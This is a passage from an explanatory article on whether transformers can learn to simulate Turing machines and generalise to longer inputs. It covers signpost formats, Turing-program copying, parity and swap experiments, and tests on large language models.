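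This is consistent with Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that transformers can solve every polynomial-time problem if they write enough steps. Their proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that Kraus and colleagues' idealised learner is sure to find them. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, the learner isn't guaranteed to find such weights for the five-cup problem, even when the training data gives the arrangement after every shuffle. Kraus and colleagues' theorem implies that for a problem outside TC0, length generalisation must sometimes fail if the test problems are long enough relative to the training problems, but it doesn't rule out generalising from 30 shuffles to 60.

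### Copying and finding the latest value

Kraus and colleagues trace the difficulty to two operations that simulating a Turing machine seems to require, one of which is copying. A transformer usually copies by finding where the token it just wrote appeared earlier in the text, then writing the token that followed it. This works for *red blue green*. But in *red blue red green*, *red* is followed by *blue* once and *green* once, so the method doesn't determine which to write. Matching the last two tokens helps only until a pair repeats.

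The other is finding the latest value. In the earlier example, a Turing machine moves back and forth between two squares and changes the symbol on each. Square 0 starts with a 0, then receives a 1 at step 1 and a 0 at step 3. A program that counts finds one 1 and one 0 in the log for square 0, but those counts don't show which symbol was written last.

To fix this, Kraus and colleagues give each square its own token, called a signpost, and record changes instead of values. In the table, c1 and c2 are the signposts for the two squares.

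| Step | State | Signpost | Change logged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | c1 | 0→1 |
| 2 | B | c2 | 0→1 |
| 3 | A | c1 | 1→0 |
| 4 | B | c2 | 1→0 |
| 5 | A | c1 | to be written |

To write the last entry, the network needs the current symbol on c1. For each symbol it calculates

$$\text{balance}=\text{starting value}+\text{changes to it}-\text{changes from it},$$

where the starting value is 1 for the symbol that was on the square at the beginning and 0 for any other. The balance of 0 is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the balance of 1 is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. The square therefore holds a 0, and the order of the entries doesn't matter. The signposts also save the network from working out the square by adding up all past moves, as it has to do in Pérez and colleagues' construction.

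With this format, the idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine and continue correctly beyond the training length, using about four tokens per step for a machine with one tape. However, the vocabulary must grow with the machine's memory. Writing the signposts in digits would keep the vocabulary fixed, but the TC0 limit would then apply again. By Cui and colleagues' standard, the result therefore concerns a family of models rather than one fixed system. Kraus and colleagues point out that a real model has a fixed window anyway, and that a window of *N* tokens needs at most *N*/2 signposts.

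### Parity, formulas and swaps

To test the theory, Kraus and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models with 25 million weights from scratch on three tasks. For the results below, they trained the models on problems of length up to 30 and tested them on problems of length up to 60.

| Task | Plain steps | Changed format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of a string of bits | Odd or even after every bit | Only the switches between odd and even | Plain steps fail; the new format works up to 60 bits |
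| Truth value of a logical formula | The value of each part | The same, with signposts | Clearly better with signposts |
| Five objects that swap places | The full arrangement after every swap | Signposts, with or without a log of changes | Signposts alone work up to about 51 swaps; adding the log helps further |

For the bits 0010100, the plain steps are E E O O E E E, where E means even and O means odd. The shorter version is E O E. The model can produce it by alternating E and O until it has written one more token than the input has 1s, which requires only counting. For each step of the plain version, the model has to find the bit at the matching position in the input.

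The results support the theory, but they are better than a typical training run would produce. Kraus and colleagues trained 21 networks for each task and format and report the best three, chosen partly by their scores on problems longer than the training ones. In the formula task, the signposts also show which parts each operator combines and in what order, so the software that prepares the input has already done the parsing. When the training problems had up to 50 swaps, only one run generalised well, and it used both changes. Kraus and colleagues suspect these networks needed more training.

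A separate analysis, with two kinds of object instead of five, matches the errors to the two obstacles. Signposts greatly reduced copying errors, but the models still updated the arrangement wrongly on longer problems. With the log of changes, these update errors stayed rare.

### Rewriting the tape at every step

*Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) had taken nearly the opposite approach, in which the model copies the whole tape at every step with a small change. This is how the model adds 4,324 and 139. A letter marks the digit in use (a for 0, b for 1 and so on), and the brackets hold the carry and the result so far.

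| Line the model writes | Calculation |
|---|---|
| 432e+13j (1,3) | 4 + 9 = 13, so write 3 and carry 1 |
| 43c+1d (0,63) | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 |
| 4d+b (0,463) | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| e+^ (0,4463) | 4, as the second number has no digits left |

Hou and colleagues used a position encoding designed for copying, in which some attention heads attend only to the last few tokens and others ignore position. After training on numbers of up to 50 digits, a model with 150 million weights got 98% of 100-digit sums right. Each sum takes about 100 lines, which implies roughly one error per 5,000 lines. Multiplying a 100-digit number by a one- or three-digit number gave the right answer 97% of the time.

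The method copies by matching the last few tokens, so repeats are still a problem. Hou and colleagues' proof that it can simulate Turing machines requires that no run of *n* tokens occurs twice. Random digits rarely repeat a long run, but 1,111,111,111 + 2,222,222,222 is full of repeated runs. A high score on random sums may therefore hide failures on specially chosen ones, as with the addition heuristics. Kraus and colleagues note that the no-repeat condition also rules out full Turing-completeness.

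The main support for the word "universal" in Hou and colleagues' title is an experiment with ten random Turing machines. Networks predicted the next state almost perfectly on tapes two to three times as long as those in training, but they had to predict only one step. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that errors could accumulate over a longer run, and that in some of their experiments accuracy fell on inputs only slightly longer than those in training.

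### Do the theorems apply to large models?

The idealised learner starts from nothing, sees every short input for a single task and finds a solution close to the simplest one that fits them all, whereas a large language model learns from a sample of text on many subjects. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the limits still hold after such training, using Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 70 billion weights.

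The theory poorly predicted what the models could do from a prompt alone. Under the theory, copying forwards and backwards are equally hard, but every model was better at copying forwards. The models also copied strings of up to 50 tokens almost perfectly when the strings contained repeated tokens, though C-RASP offers no guarantee for this task. Models trained on text get a lot of practice at continuing a passage they have seen before, which probably explains both results.

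The predicted weakness appeared in longer texts. When Veitsman and colleagues had the models copy about 500 tokens of meaningless Latin-like text, most errors began at words that were followed by different words in different places. The models copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly, perhaps because meaning helps determine the next word. After fine-tuning, the difference between the two directions disappeared on the tasks for which the theory guarantees length generalisation. Veitsman and colleagues conclude that training on text strengthens some abilities but does not remove the limits on length.

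Kraus and colleagues' formats also helped existing models without further training. When three open models with 7 to 70 billion weights were given examples that used ordinary numbers as signposts, their accuracy on logical formulas and swaps generally rose, especially on longer problems. The models were also better at reporting the final values of variables in a program when comments recorded each change, such as "node_b: 1 -> 0". These results show that the format matters, but the formula and swap problems had at most 30 steps, too few to show that it removes the limit.

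Reinforcement learning is further from the theory, because the model writes its own steps and the reward depends on the final answer. The closest result, from Abbe and colleagues, concerns chains of thought without worked examples and suggests that an untrained network would rarely begin to learn a task like the rings. But a language model has already been trained on many worked solutions, and rewards could favour formats that avoid the two obstacles, such as numbering the steps or restating old values. The theorems don't establish whether this happens.

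The results on long runs broadly match what the theory predicts. GPT-5 kept a running total over more than 2,000 words, but adding a list of numbers is a problem in TC0. The tag systems that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on use only five different letters, so the same short sequences of letters recur constantly in the strings it had to copy. Ambiguous copying could therefore explain some of its errors, but so could the growth of the strings.
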